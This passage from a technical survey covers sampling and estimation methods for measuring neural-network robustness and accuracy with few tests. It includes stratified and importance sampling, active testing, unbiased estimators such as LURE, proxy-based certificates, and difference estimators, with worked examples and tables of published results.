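The damaging mistake is to wrongly assume that a large stratum is almost uniform. In the last row, the evaluator believes that one in 1,000 large-margin regions is non-robust, but the true figure is one in 50. The evaluator therefore makes only 92 checks on 80% of the population, so the estimate is less precise than under proportional allocation.

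A small pilot sample can easily lead to this mistake. Suppose the evaluator first tests ten regions from each stratum. There is about an 82% chance (0.98^10) that all ten large-margin regions will be robust. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum will then be zero, and the Neyman formula will give it no further checks, even though it is the largest. If the evaluator keeps the pilot results in the final estimate, the stratum counts as having no non-robust regions. The same sometimes happens with the medium-margin stratum. Over repeated samples, the estimate would average about 6% instead of 7.6%, so this procedure is biased as well as imprecise. Using the pilot only to set the allocation removes the bias, provided that every stratum receives new checks afterwards.

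Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, calculated when an even split beats an allocation based on a pilot. For outcomes that follow a bell curve and a pilot of 20 people, the even split is better unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the ratio falls to 1.23. Pilots are even less reliable when most of the variation comes from rare, extreme results. Non-robust regions in a mostly robust stratum are results of this kind, so in robustness tests the ratio probably has to be larger before a pilot-based allocation beats an even split.

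Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated pilots based on four real field experiments. With 30 people in the pilot, the average loss of precision from Neyman allocation was infinite in six of nine designs, because a group whose pilot results all agreed received nobody in the main experiment. Yamin's alternative calculates a range of plausible standard deviations for each group instead of a single estimate. With two groups, it applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints of these ranges. A small pilot gives wide ranges and an allocation close to an even split, while a larger one moves the allocation towards Neyman's. In the stratified design with a pilot of 500, the alternative achieved 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the usual method.

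Kumar and Raj update the allocation throughout testing. They start with 5 or 10 tests per stratum, then recalculate the standard deviations after every 10 or 20 more tests. In their experiments, this reduced the variance by 5% to 18% compared with a single recalculation. However, the selection probabilities change in response to the results, so avoiding bias requires extra care.

### Results from accuracy testing

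In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) estimated the accuracy of small networks on MNIST from samples of 35 to 180 labelled digits, repeating each experiment 50 times. They divided the digits into three strata by the network's confidence. The 80% with the highest confidence received 20% of the tests, while the next 10% and the lowest 10% received 40% each. For three normally trained networks, the variance of the estimate was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that under simple random sampling.

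Li and colleagues then trained three networks on data in which the labels of two digits, such as 0 and 8, were swapped, and tested them on correctly labelled digits. The variance was now 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as under simple random sampling. Each network had learned the wrong labels for about a fifth of the digits and gave those wrong answers as confidently as its right ones, so its confidence was of little use for locating the errors.

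The allocation alone accounts for a loss of this size. If all three strata have the same error rate, putting 20% of the tests in a stratum with 80% of the weight multiplies the variance by 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25. A sample of 180 then gives only as much precision as 55 ordinary tests. Proportional allocation with the same strata would have lost almost no precision. Swapped labels are an extreme fault, but a mismatch between training and use is a common reason for testing a model again.

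Fogliato and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. Neyman allocation based on the model's own confidence was less precise than simple random sampling on 14 of the 34 tasks. It did worst on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, where its variance was 1.38 times that of simple random sampling. When a model is overconfident, its high-confidence stratum looks almost uniform, so Neyman allocation gives that stratum too few tests. Proportional allocation with the same strata was never more than 2% worse than simple random sampling.

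Using the larger model's scores, corrected against labelled data, reduced the ImageNet-A figure to 0.50. But the correction used labels for half of each dataset, which an evaluator with a budget of a few hundred tests would not have. The gains also shrank on unfamiliar data. On wildlife-camera pictures that differed from the training data, Neyman allocation was often less precise than simple random sampling.

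In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on language models for code. They used 17 trained models and three tasks: recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing, finding security flaws and identifying code that needs rework. They combined 12 selection methods with seven scores, added simple random sampling as a baseline, and ran everything 30 times. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimate after 200 tests.

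| Method | Matching code | Security flaws | Code needing rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Neyman allocation, confidence strata | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Neyman allocation, feature-distance strata | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Spread-out strata, confidence | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

With confidence strata, Neyman allocation did worse than simple random sampling on all three tasks. On matching code, its 200 tests gave an estimate about as accurate as 57 randomly sampled tests would. It did much better when the strata were based on a feature-based score that compares an input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from those of other classes. But another feature-based score raised its error to 7.4 points on code needing rework, so feature-based scores don't always help.

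The last row uses KCenterHT, which picks scores as far apart as possible and assigns each input to the nearest one. Its error was between 1.9 and 3.3 points for every combination of task and score, and never higher than that of simple random sampling. In earlier experiments by Guerriero and colleagues on image classifiers, Neyman allocation was often among the most accurate methods. Asgari and colleagues conclude that such rankings only partly carry over to code.

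### Whether the gains carry over to robustness

All of these comparisons measured accuracy on unaltered inputs. The formulas also hold for robustness, but the gain depends on how much the rate of non-robust regions differs between strata. A score that predicts mistakes on unaltered inputs may not predict failures near them. Margin is a plausible choice, but even a seed with a large margin can have a failure close by if the class scores change quickly as the input changes.

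For stratification to help, robustness must also vary between regions. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier had a strict non-robust share of 100%. Every stratum would have the same rate, so no grouping could improve the estimate. Stratification is more useful for networks that resist attack in some regions but not others, or under the lenient definition of a non-robust region.

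For the average failure probability, the gain also depends on how many tests the evaluator runs in each region. In the earlier example, the between-region variance was 0.01 and the within-region variance was 0.02. Suppose the strata explain half of the between-region variance. With one random test per region, proportional allocation reduces the variance of the estimate by only 17%, because most of that variance comes from the randomness of the single test. With 14 tests per region, the reduction is 44%.

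An evaluator can measure the benefit for a particular network by running local checks on a few dozen regions from each stratum and comparing the failure rates. Until then, proportional allocation is the safer choice, because it loses almost no precision if the score turns out to be useless.

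## Testing suspect regions more often without biasing the estimate

Random sampling works well for estimating how common failures are, but it finds few failures for engineers to study. In the made-up population, 400 random checks find about 30 non-robust regions, while 400 checks on small-margin regions alone would find about 240.

With importance sampling, the evaluator can use one sample both to examine suspect regions and to estimate overall robustness, by making suspect regions more likely to be drawn and correcting for this with the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. The estimate is unbiased as long as every region has a nonzero probability of being drawn, so the evaluator can choose probabilities that make it precise.

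### How much more often to draw a suspect region

Suppose a proxy score indicates how likely each region is to be non-robust. Let *rᵢ* be the non-robust share among regions with the same score as region *i*, *wᵢ* the region's operational weight and *qᵢ* its chance of selection on each draw. With *n* draws with replacement, the estimate of the non-robust share *p* has variance

(1/*n*)(Σ *wᵢ*²*rᵢ*/*qᵢ* − *p*²).

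Raising *qᵢ* slightly shrinks the sum at a rate of *wᵢ*²*rᵢ*/*qᵢ*². As with Neyman allocation, the best choice makes this rate the same everywhere, which happens when

*qᵢ* is proportional to *wᵢ*√*rᵢ*.

In the example, a small-margin region is 30 times as likely to be non-robust as a large-margin one, but the evaluator should draw it only about 5.5 (√30) times as often.

| Chance of selection proportional to | Draws on large, medium, small margins | Non-robust results | Standard error |
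|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (random sampling) | 320, 60, 20 | 30 | 1.32 points |
| Weight × √(non-robust rate) | 207, 122, 71 | 71 | 1.03 points |
| Weight × non-robust rate | 84, 158, 158 | 128 | 1.32 points |

The square-root rule is nearly as precise as Neyman allocation, which reaches 0.98 points by also fixing the number of checks in each group.

Drawing regions in proportion to the failure rate itself is exactly as precise as random sampling in any population, because the sum in the variance formula equals *p* under both rules. It finds four times as many non-robust regions, although about 15 of the 128 are repeats. If the score is accurate, an evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can therefore use this rule without losing precision.

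In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used the proportional rule to estimate accuracy, drawing each input in proportion to its estimated chance of being misclassified. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out that when the results are unknown, it is better to draw each input in proportion to the root mean square of its possible results than to their average. When each result is 0 or 1, this is the square-root rule.

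### When earlier results guide the next choice

After finding a non-robust region, the evaluator may want to test similar ones next. The evaluator then can't calculate the ordinary weights, because a region's overall inclusion probability depends on the results of other regions, including some that are never tested. But the evaluator still knows *qₘ*, the probability at step *m* of drawing the region that was drawn.

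If the draws are with replacement, dividing each result by this chance is enough to avoid bias. Without replacement, the same division gives a biased estimate. Suppose there are *N* equally common regions and *zₘ* is 1 if the region drawn at step *m* is non-robust and 0 otherwise. Then *zₘ*/(*Nqₘ*) accounts only for the regions still untested at that step, so it leaves out every failure already found.

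Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, add the known failures back:

*aₘ* = *zₘ*/(*Nqₘ*) + (1/*N*)(*z*₁ + … + *zₘ*₋₁).

Each *aₘ* is an unbiased estimate of the non-robust share as long as every untested region had some chance of selection, no matter how the evaluator used the earlier results. The plain average of these estimates is called PURE ("plain unbiased risk estimator"). PURE has the flaw of weighting early draws more heavily than late ones, even if every draw is uniform.

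LURE, the "levelled" version, corrects this by giving the later *aₘ* more weight. For *M* tests, it simplifies to

estimate = (1/*M*) Σ *vₘzₘ*, with *vₘ* = 1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*qₘ*) − 1).

If all the draws are uniform, or if the evaluator tests the whole population, every *vₘ* is 1 and LURE is the ordinary average. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is no higher than PURE's under a mild condition on the selection chances.

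Suppose ten regions are equally common, three of them are non-robust, and the evaluator can test three regions. The evaluator first draws a suspicious region that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, and it is non-robust. The evaluator then raises the chances of similar regions and draws one that had a 1 in 3 chance, which is also non-robust. Last, the evaluator draws a region that looked safe and had a 1 in 16 chance, and it is robust.

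| Draw | Chance of selection | Result | *aₘ* | LURE weight *vₘ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | Non-robust | 50% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | Non-robust | 40% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 in 16 | Robust | 20% | 2.00 |

The plain average of the results is 67%, far above the true 30%. PURE gives 37%, the average of the *aₘ* column, and LURE gives (0.61 + 0.42)/3, or 34%. If the third region had been non-robust, LURE would have given 101%, even though a share can't exceed 100%.

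The formula applies when every region has the same operational weight. If the weights differ, the evaluator replaces *zₘ* with the product of *N*, the region's weight, and the region's result.

### Active testing and DeepEST

Farquhar and colleagues developed LURE mainly for choosing training data. Kossen and colleagues applied it to evaluation, where the expensive step is labelling the test inputs. They used a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the true labels and so suggest where the tested model was likely to be wrong. With suitable surrogates, their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

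The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 clothing pictures and used its own uncertainty to choose the tests, which gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler type of model, worked better than every other surrogate they tried in that experiment, probably because it made different mistakes from the network. On larger datasets, they used several separately trained networks together as the surrogate, which identified many of the errors that the tested network made with high confidence.

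*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, also 2021) proposed DeepEST, a method designed to find many errors while estimating accuracy. On each draw after the first, DeepEST has an 80% chance of using scores to look for clusters of likely errors and a 20% chance of picking an input uniformly at random. It uses the same estimator as PURE. The table compares DeepEST with random sampling, using 200 tests and 30 repetitions. One version used the network's confidence as its score, and the other combined confidence with distance from the training data. A relative squared error below 1 means DeepEST was more precise than random sampling.

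| Network and data | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Relative squared error: confidence | Relative squared error: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 2 | 45 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 3 | 65 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 38 | 106 | 71 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 85 | 25 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 57 | 131 | 109 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

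For LeNet5, the confidence version found about half of the 132 errors among the 10,000 test pictures, but it was less precise than random sampling for all five networks. The combined version found fewer errors but was more precise for three of the five. Thirty repetitions are too few to measure these ratios accurately, so the very low values for MNIST may be partly luck.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST again in their 2024 DeepSample comparison of eight methods, which used nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. DeepEST still found many errors but never ranked among the three most precise methods. A simpler method called SUPS, which sets each input's chance of being selected in proportion to its score before testing starts, found almost as many errors. With confidence as the score and 200 tests, SUPS found 70 errors on average on MNIST, compared with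 81 for DeepEST and 15 for random sampling. Its estimates on MNIST were about as precise as those from random sampling, which the variance formula predicts for an accurate score.

Another method, 2-UPS, first picks a group of inputs with probability proportional to the group's total score, then picks an input from that group at random. Its estimates were sometimes far off when it found an error that the network had made confidently. It had by far the largest root-mean-square error of any method for one MNIST network, although its median error was similar to the others'. Kossen and colleagues report median errors in their image experiments, so their savings could look smaller under a measure that fully counts rare, large estimation errors.

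### What a misleading score does

The 10,000-region example shows how these jumps arise. Suppose a faulty score makes large-margin regions look almost always robust, so the evaluator gives them 5% of the draws, medium-margin regions 60% and small-margin regions 35%. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is about 2.6 points, about twice that of random sampling, so the 400 checks are only as precise as 107 random ones.

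Large-margin regions hold 80% of the weight but receive 5% of the draws, so each result from them gets a weight of 16. Drawing a single non-robust region from this group raises the estimate by four points. About two samples in three contain no such region, and in those samples the estimate averages about 6%, compared with the true 7.6%. The usual formula would then give a standard error of only about 0.45 points, so the evaluator would be confident in an estimate that is too low.

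Mixing the faulty chances with uniform ones greatly reduces this problem, as the table shows.

| Share of uniform sampling | Draws on large, medium, small margins | Non-robust results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20, 240, 140 | 132 | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 80, 204, 116 | 112 | 1.34 points |
| 50% | 170, 150, 80 | 81 | 1.05 points |
| 100% | 320, 60, 20 | 30 | 1.32 points |

A half-and-half mixture is more precise than random sampling and finds almost three times as many non-robust regions, even though the score is badly wrong about 80% of the population. The score is still useful because it correctly identifies regions with medium and small margins as riskier, and only exaggerates how much riskier they are.

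The mixture also limits how much a useless score can worsen the estimate. No region's chance of being picked can fall below half its chance under random sampling, so no result can get more than twice the weight it would have under random sampling. For a small non-robust share, this keeps the variance to at most about double that of random sampling. Kossen and colleagues and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use similar safeguards, but they set the minimum chance low. A small uniform share keeps every chance above zero, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In the example, a 10% share still leaves a standard error of 1.65 points.

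Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data instead of fixing it at one half. They estimate the size of the model's errors for different kinds of input, then calculate the expected variance for a range of mixtures and pick the mixture with the lowest. This fails if the evaluator uses the same error estimates to set the original chances, because the chosen mixture then never includes uniform sampling. To avoid this, Li and colleagues assume that the error estimates could be wrong by up to a certain amount and choose the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. They set that amount by cross-validation, which means trying different values on held-out data.

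Li and colleagues usually mix the two probabilities geometrically, by multiplying powers of them. This did better than ordinary averaging on their survey data.

They tested the method on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, on census data about age and income in California, and on three collections of text. On the survey, ordinary active sampling was much less precise than uniform sampling when they had little data for learning where the model made mistakes. The robust mixture was never worse than either, and it moved closer to active sampling as the error estimates improved. On the texts, the chance of selecting each text was based on the confidence that GPT-4o reported in its own answers. That confidence was often too high, which gave some texts very small chances of selection and made the ordinary active estimates unstable. The robust mixture was almost never worse than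 uniform sampling there and sometimes much better.

In an artificial test with a deliberately misleading score, 1,400 active samples had an effective sample size of 1,213, while the robust mixture raised it to 1,491. That is only 6.5% better than uniform sampling, so the main benefit was avoiding the loss from active sampling. The mixture is guaranteed to do at least as well as uniform sampling only when the sample is large and the best mixture is estimated well. Li and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of the allowed error can push the mixture too far toward either uniform or active sampling.

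These experiments all estimated averages of labels or similar statistics, so none measured the gain for robustness estimates. An evaluator with no pilot data on local checks could start with a half-and-half mixture and adjust it as results come in, using LURE to keep the estimate unbiased.

### Testing language models with fewer labels

Active testing can require a lot of computation, because the original version often retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived and ran the tested model on every available input. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, removed most of this computation. They never update their surrogate, which is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the tested model. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 successfully guided tests of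 the 70-billion-parameter version. The evaluator can also choose inputs without the large model's answers, and then needs to run that model only on the inputs selected for labelling.

Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the method typically reduced the median squared error of the estimate by 32%, so random sampling would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels to match it. The method did poorly in one case, when the larger Llama model was both surrogate and target on a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced this to many incorrect labels in the dataset. A wrongly labelled sentence can look easy to both models, so it is unlikely to be selected but has a large effect on the estimate when it is.

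They also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The resampling doesn't account for how earlier results influenced later choices, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

A robustness evaluator could make the same savings by running a quick attack on a small network to score every region, then running a slow formal verifier on the large network only in the sampled regions. The gain would depend on whether the two networks are weak in the same regions, which the experiments on ordinary text classification do not show.

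*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the test results of earlier models to help predict a new model's results. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for each untested input and how uncertain that prediction is. If earlier models tended to fail the same two questions, a new model's result on one helps predict its result on the other.

ProEval uses this statistical model both to estimate average performance and to find failures, but chooses inputs differently for each. For the estimate, it picks the input that would most reduce the uncertainty of the average. For failures, it favours inputs with a high predicted failure score or high uncertainty. Huang and colleagues report that it needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true score, often only 1 to 27 inputs. When it also generated new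 test questions, it found failures at two to five times the rate of other generation methods.

Huang and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but they use the word differently from survey statisticians. ProEval does not select its estimation inputs at random with known probabilities, so weighting cannot correct for the inputs it never selects. Its proof assumes that the new model's pattern of results comes from the same distribution as those of the earlier models. That may be reasonable for successive versions of one model, but it is riskier for a network with a new kind of adversarial training, which could be weak in regions where the earlier models were strong.

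As a partial safeguard, the system groups models with similar results on other benchmarks and gives no estimate if the new model's group contains fewer than three earlier models. This can detect an unusual model, but only if its results on those benchmarks also differ. To get an estimate that does not rely on this assumption, an evaluator could draw tests at random using ProEval's predictions as scores, then weight the results with LURE. That would probably take many more than 27 tests.

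### Why an average can hide the worst cases

Even a perfect estimate of the overall non-robust share, 7.6% in the example, may not measure what matters most to someone worried about attacks. An attacker who can choose the input will target the small-margin regions, 60% of which are non-robust.

Reporting the groups separately helps, and importance sampling makes this more practical. The half-and-half mixture puts 80 checks on small-margin regions, so the standard error of their 60% rate is about 5.5 points, compared with 11 points for the 20 checks in a typical random sample. But each group's rate is still an average, and a few hundred checks are unlikely to include the weakest region in a large population.

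Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for extreme weaknesses by planting them. They select training pictures that seem close to a class boundary and change each label to the most plausible wrong class. They then train a network on the altered data and keep the relabelled pictures, or canaries, whose wrong labels it has learned. For each canary, they search for a small change that makes the network predict the original label.

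When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were altered, an ordinary attack changed an adversarially trained network's label for 36.8% of the normal pictures it had classified correctly. Within the same radius of 8 brightness steps, the search restored the original label for 91.1% of the canaries the network had learned. About 61% needed no more than half that radius. Networks with formal guarantees were also less robust around canaries. With randomized smoothing, one such method, the average certified radius was 0.061 around canaries and 0.449 around normal pictures. The search never found a violation of a guarantee within the certified radius.

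The 91.1% does not mean that ordinary testing missed failures in 91.1% of any natural group of regions. The canaries have false labels, and the rest of the training data should pull the network back towards the true ones, so restoring a true label may well be easier than producing an error on a normal picture. The method also requires retraining the network, so it tests the training method more than a finished product. Jung and Szyller say that the audit supports no conclusion about an average sample.

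Comparisons between defences also depend on which canaries are counted. Three kinds of adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy under ordinary attack, between 49.8% and 52.7%, but their recovery rates ranged from 64.3% for TRADES to 91.1% for the standard method. These rates count only the canaries that each network learned, which were 98% of the planted canaries for TRADES and 67% for the standard method. As a share of all planted canaries, the recovery rates are about 63% for TRADES and 61% for the standard method.

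A manufacturer deciding whether a road-sign reader will cope with everyday camera noise needs the weighted estimate, which measures how often failures will occur in use. The canary audit is more relevant to someone choosing a training method for a system that attackers will probe, because it shows how fragile the trained network can be around its weakest examples. Neither can replace the other, because the audit lacks operational weights and the estimate cannot identify the single worst region.

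## Using cheap predictions for the regions that are not tested

A proxy score can help an evaluator choose which regions to test. The evaluator can also calculate the score for every region in the sampling frame and use it to predict what local checks would find in the untested regions.

Suppose a proxy labels each of the 10,000 regions in the made-up population as robust or non-robust. It correctly flags 560 of the 760 non-robust regions and misses the other 200, or 2% of the population. It also wrongly flags 300 robust regions, or 3%. The estimated non-robust share is therefore 8.6%, while the true share is 7.6%. This estimate has no sampling error, because it covers every region, but it has a bias of one percentage point. The evaluator has to run the compute-intensive check on some of the regions to find out how the proxy errs.

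### Finding the margin that matches a radius

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's margin as the proxy and compares it with the distance from the seed to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If that distance is within the radius, the region is non-robust. Measuring the distance requires a long attack, while computing the margin takes one run of the network.

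A network is margin-consistent if the margin and the distance put all inputs in the same order. For any radius, using the largest margin among the non-robust regions as a cut-off then separates them perfectly from the robust regions. If the margin puts two seeds in the wrong order, no cut-off works for a radius between their distances, because the non-robust region has the larger margin.

Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement between margin and distance on 32 adversarially trained networks, using 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for each. For 30 of the networks, between 84% and 93% of pairs of pictures had the same order by margin as by distance. For the other two, the figures were only 64% and 72%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

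They then estimated robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly and that no attack within the radius can change:

1. Draw 500 test pictures at random and use an attack to measure each one's distance to a different answer.
2. Mark a picture as non-robust if the distance is within the radius, here 8 brightness steps.
3. Try margin cut-offs that catch at least 80% of the non-robust pictures, and keep the one that best reproduces the robust accuracy of the 500.
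4. Count the pictures in the whole test set that the network classifies correctly with a margin above the cut-off.

For most networks, the average error was below two percentage points with as few as 300 attacked pictures. That may be only a modest improvement on simple random sampling, which has an average error of about 2.3 points with the same number of attacked pictures if half of all the pictures are robust.

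The method is accurate when false alarms and misses cancel out. Step 3 balances them as closely as possible in the sample, so they should roughly balance in the whole test set too. But the estimate can still be biased, because the 80% minimum can make a balance impossible. Suppose half the pictures are non-robust, and a cut-off that catches 80% of them also flags half of the robust ones. Misses then make up 10% of all pictures and false alarms 25%, so the estimated robust accuracy is 15 points too low. This bias probably explains why the estimates were poor for the two networks whose margins were only weakly correlated with distance.

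### Predicting failure probabilities by regression

Li and colleagues, who tested a network on computer-generated handwritten characters, predict each region's failure probability instead of a yes-or-no result. They wanted to know what share of characters have a failure probability below a threshold, which they set as low as 10^−15. Multilevel splitting can measure such small probabilities, but it took about 100 seconds per character. Their method, ACE, uses splitting on some characters and regression for the rest. In the largest version they tested, it works as follows:

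1. Generate 800 characters and run the network on 200 random inputs around each one. For each input, record how far the best other class is ahead of the network's original answer. This lead is normally negative, and a positive lead is a failure.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the leads for each character. If the leads follow a bell curve, the failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds −μ/σ.
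3. Run splitting on 60 of the characters.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the splitting result from the logarithm of the bell-curve result.
5. Use the line to predict the failure probabilities of the other 740 characters.
6. For each character, calculate the chance that its failure probability is below the threshold, given the uncertainty of the prediction, and average these chances.

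For example, a mean lead of −12 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a bell-curve estimate of about 10^−9, or one in a billion. If the line shows that the splitting exponent is typically 0.8 times the bell-curve exponent, ACE predicts 10^−7.2, or about one in 16 million.

The bell curve is a reasonable starting point for small regions because each pixel's change shifts the lead by a small amount, and the sum of many small independent shifts is approximately normal. The approximation gets worse as the radius grows.

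Li and colleagues ran each method 30 times. The table shows the average estimate of the share of characters below each threshold, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Method | Characters | Hours | Below 10^−5 | Below 10^−10 | Below 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 25 | 2.0 | 96.7% (4.5) | – | – |
| Splitting alone | 70 | 2.0 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
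| ACE, splitting on 20 | 100 | 0.6 | 95.2% (2.4) | 86.7% (4.4) | 74.0% (6.7) |
| ACE, splitting on 60 | 800 | 1.9 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

ACE covered 800 characters in slightly less time than splitting took for 70, and its results varied much less between runs. At the first threshold, even the results of perfect checks on 800 random characters would vary by about 0.8 points, because each run draws different characters. ACE's results varied by only 0.4 points, probably because step 6 counts uncertain characters as fractions, which smooths the results.

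At the lowest threshold, the largest version of ACE averages 2.9 points less than splitting alone, although Li and colleagues describe all these methods as unbiased. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A straight line is not guaranteed to put the right number of characters on each side of a threshold, and Li and colleagues note that characters with very small failure probabilities seem to stray from the line. If the line is wrong in one direction more often than the other, the estimate is biased.

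### Approving inputs with a cheap certificate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents ProxC, a substitute for randomized smoothing that needs less computation. The method limits one kind of proxy error, approving an input whose answer an attacker has changed.

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. Two similar pictures produce very similar collections of noisy copies, so the votes must be similar too. If the winning class has a large enough majority, no change within the radius can overturn it. The proof works for any network but takes about 2,000 runs per picture. (The radius here is the straight-line distance across all pixels, so it is not comparable with a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel.)

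ProxC replaces most of those runs with a score cut-off:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled pictures from the same source as the future inputs, leaving out any that the network trained on.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of these calibration pictures.
3. Add random noise to each picture once and record the network's score for the predicted class.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off that keeps the number of uncertified pictures scoring above it within a set limit.
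5. For each new input, take the most common answer from 50 noisy copies. Then add noise once more and approve the answer if its score is above the cut-off.

The limit in step 4 has to be stricter than the final target because an attacker may be able to push an input's score above the cut-off. For a target of 5%, a radius of 0.12 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, smoothing theory gives a limit of 2.97%. ProxC requires (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) to be at most this limit, where *k* is the number of the *n* calibration pictures that are uncertified but score above the cut-off. With 500 pictures, *k* can be at most 13. At a radius of 0.5 the limit falls to 0.41%, so ProxC approves nothing with fewer than 244 calibration pictures.

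On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing certified 70.1% of pictures at a radius of 0.14. ProxC approved 56.1%, using 51 runs per picture instead of 2,000. It approved 2.3% of all pictures without support from the full certificate. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects a picture recovers the missing approvals, but raises the average to 829 runs per picture. ProxC is less useful at larger radii. At 0.5, it approved 29.0% of pictures, while smoothing certified 54.7%.

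ProxC's guarantee is weaker than the one from smoothing, which applies to a particular picture, apart from a small chance of error in counting the votes. ProxC only guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have a changed answer and still be approved. A doctor looking at one approved scan cannot tell whether it is one of them.

The errors can also be concentrated in certain kinds of input. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, ProxC approved 47.0% of pictures, but about 6% of those approvals (2.8% of all pictures) had no certificate. That share was about 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. The guarantee covers an attacker who alters inputs but not one who chooses which inputs arrive, such as someone who submits only pictures of deer.

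The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. In tests with a radius of zero, the false-approval rate averaged 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across calibration sets of 100 pictures and 0.9 across sets of 500. An evaluator who calibrates once could easily get a rate above 5%.

ProxC's rejection rate can't be used directly as an estimate of the non-robust share, because ProxC's cut-off limits false approvals but not false rejections. On ImageNet, it rejected 43.9% of pictures, although the full certificate failed for only 29.9%. An estimate of the share has to correct for both kinds of error.

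### Correcting the proxy with a random sample

The difference estimator makes this correction for any proxy. Let *zᵢ* be 1 if the local check finds region *i* non-robust and 0 otherwise, and let *ẑᵢ* be the proxy's prediction. If all regions are equally common and the evaluator checks a simple random sample, then

estimate = (average of *ẑᵢ* over all regions) + (average of *zᵢ* − *ẑᵢ* over the checked regions).

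The second average is an unbiased estimate of the error in the proxy's overall figure, so adding it removes the proxy's bias, however inaccurate the proxy is.

In the example, 400 random checks find 8 misses and 12 false alarms on average. The average correction is therefore (8 − 12)/400, or −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate from 8.6% to the true 7.6%. A particular sample might contain 10 misses and 9 false alarms, which would give an estimate of 8.85%.

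With 400 checks, the standard error depends only on the proxy's mistakes. The difference *zᵢ* − *ẑᵢ* is 1 for 2% of regions, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499. The standard error is therefore √(0.0499/400), or 1.12 percentage points, compared with 1.32 without the proxy. Matching that precision without the proxy would take a simple random sample of about 563 checks.

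With unequal operational weights or inclusion probabilities, the estimate becomes

Σ *wᵢẑᵢ* + Σ *aᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* − *ẑᵢ*)/*πᵢ*,

where both sums run over the whole frame and *aᵢ* is again 1 for a checked region and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can therefore use the same scores to choose the regions and to correct the result. The formula also works for the average failure probability, with *zᵢ* as the measured failure probability and *ẑᵢ* as the predicted one. It corrects the proxy only to match the local check, so if an attack misses failures, the corrected estimate will still be too low.

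In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to medians, regression coefficients and other statistics. They note that their method for an average is the difference estimator. They also cover cases where the scored regions are themselves a sample. If the 10,000 regions came from a much larger population and the evaluator drew the 400 checked regions separately, the standard error would rise only from 1.12 to 1.15 points.

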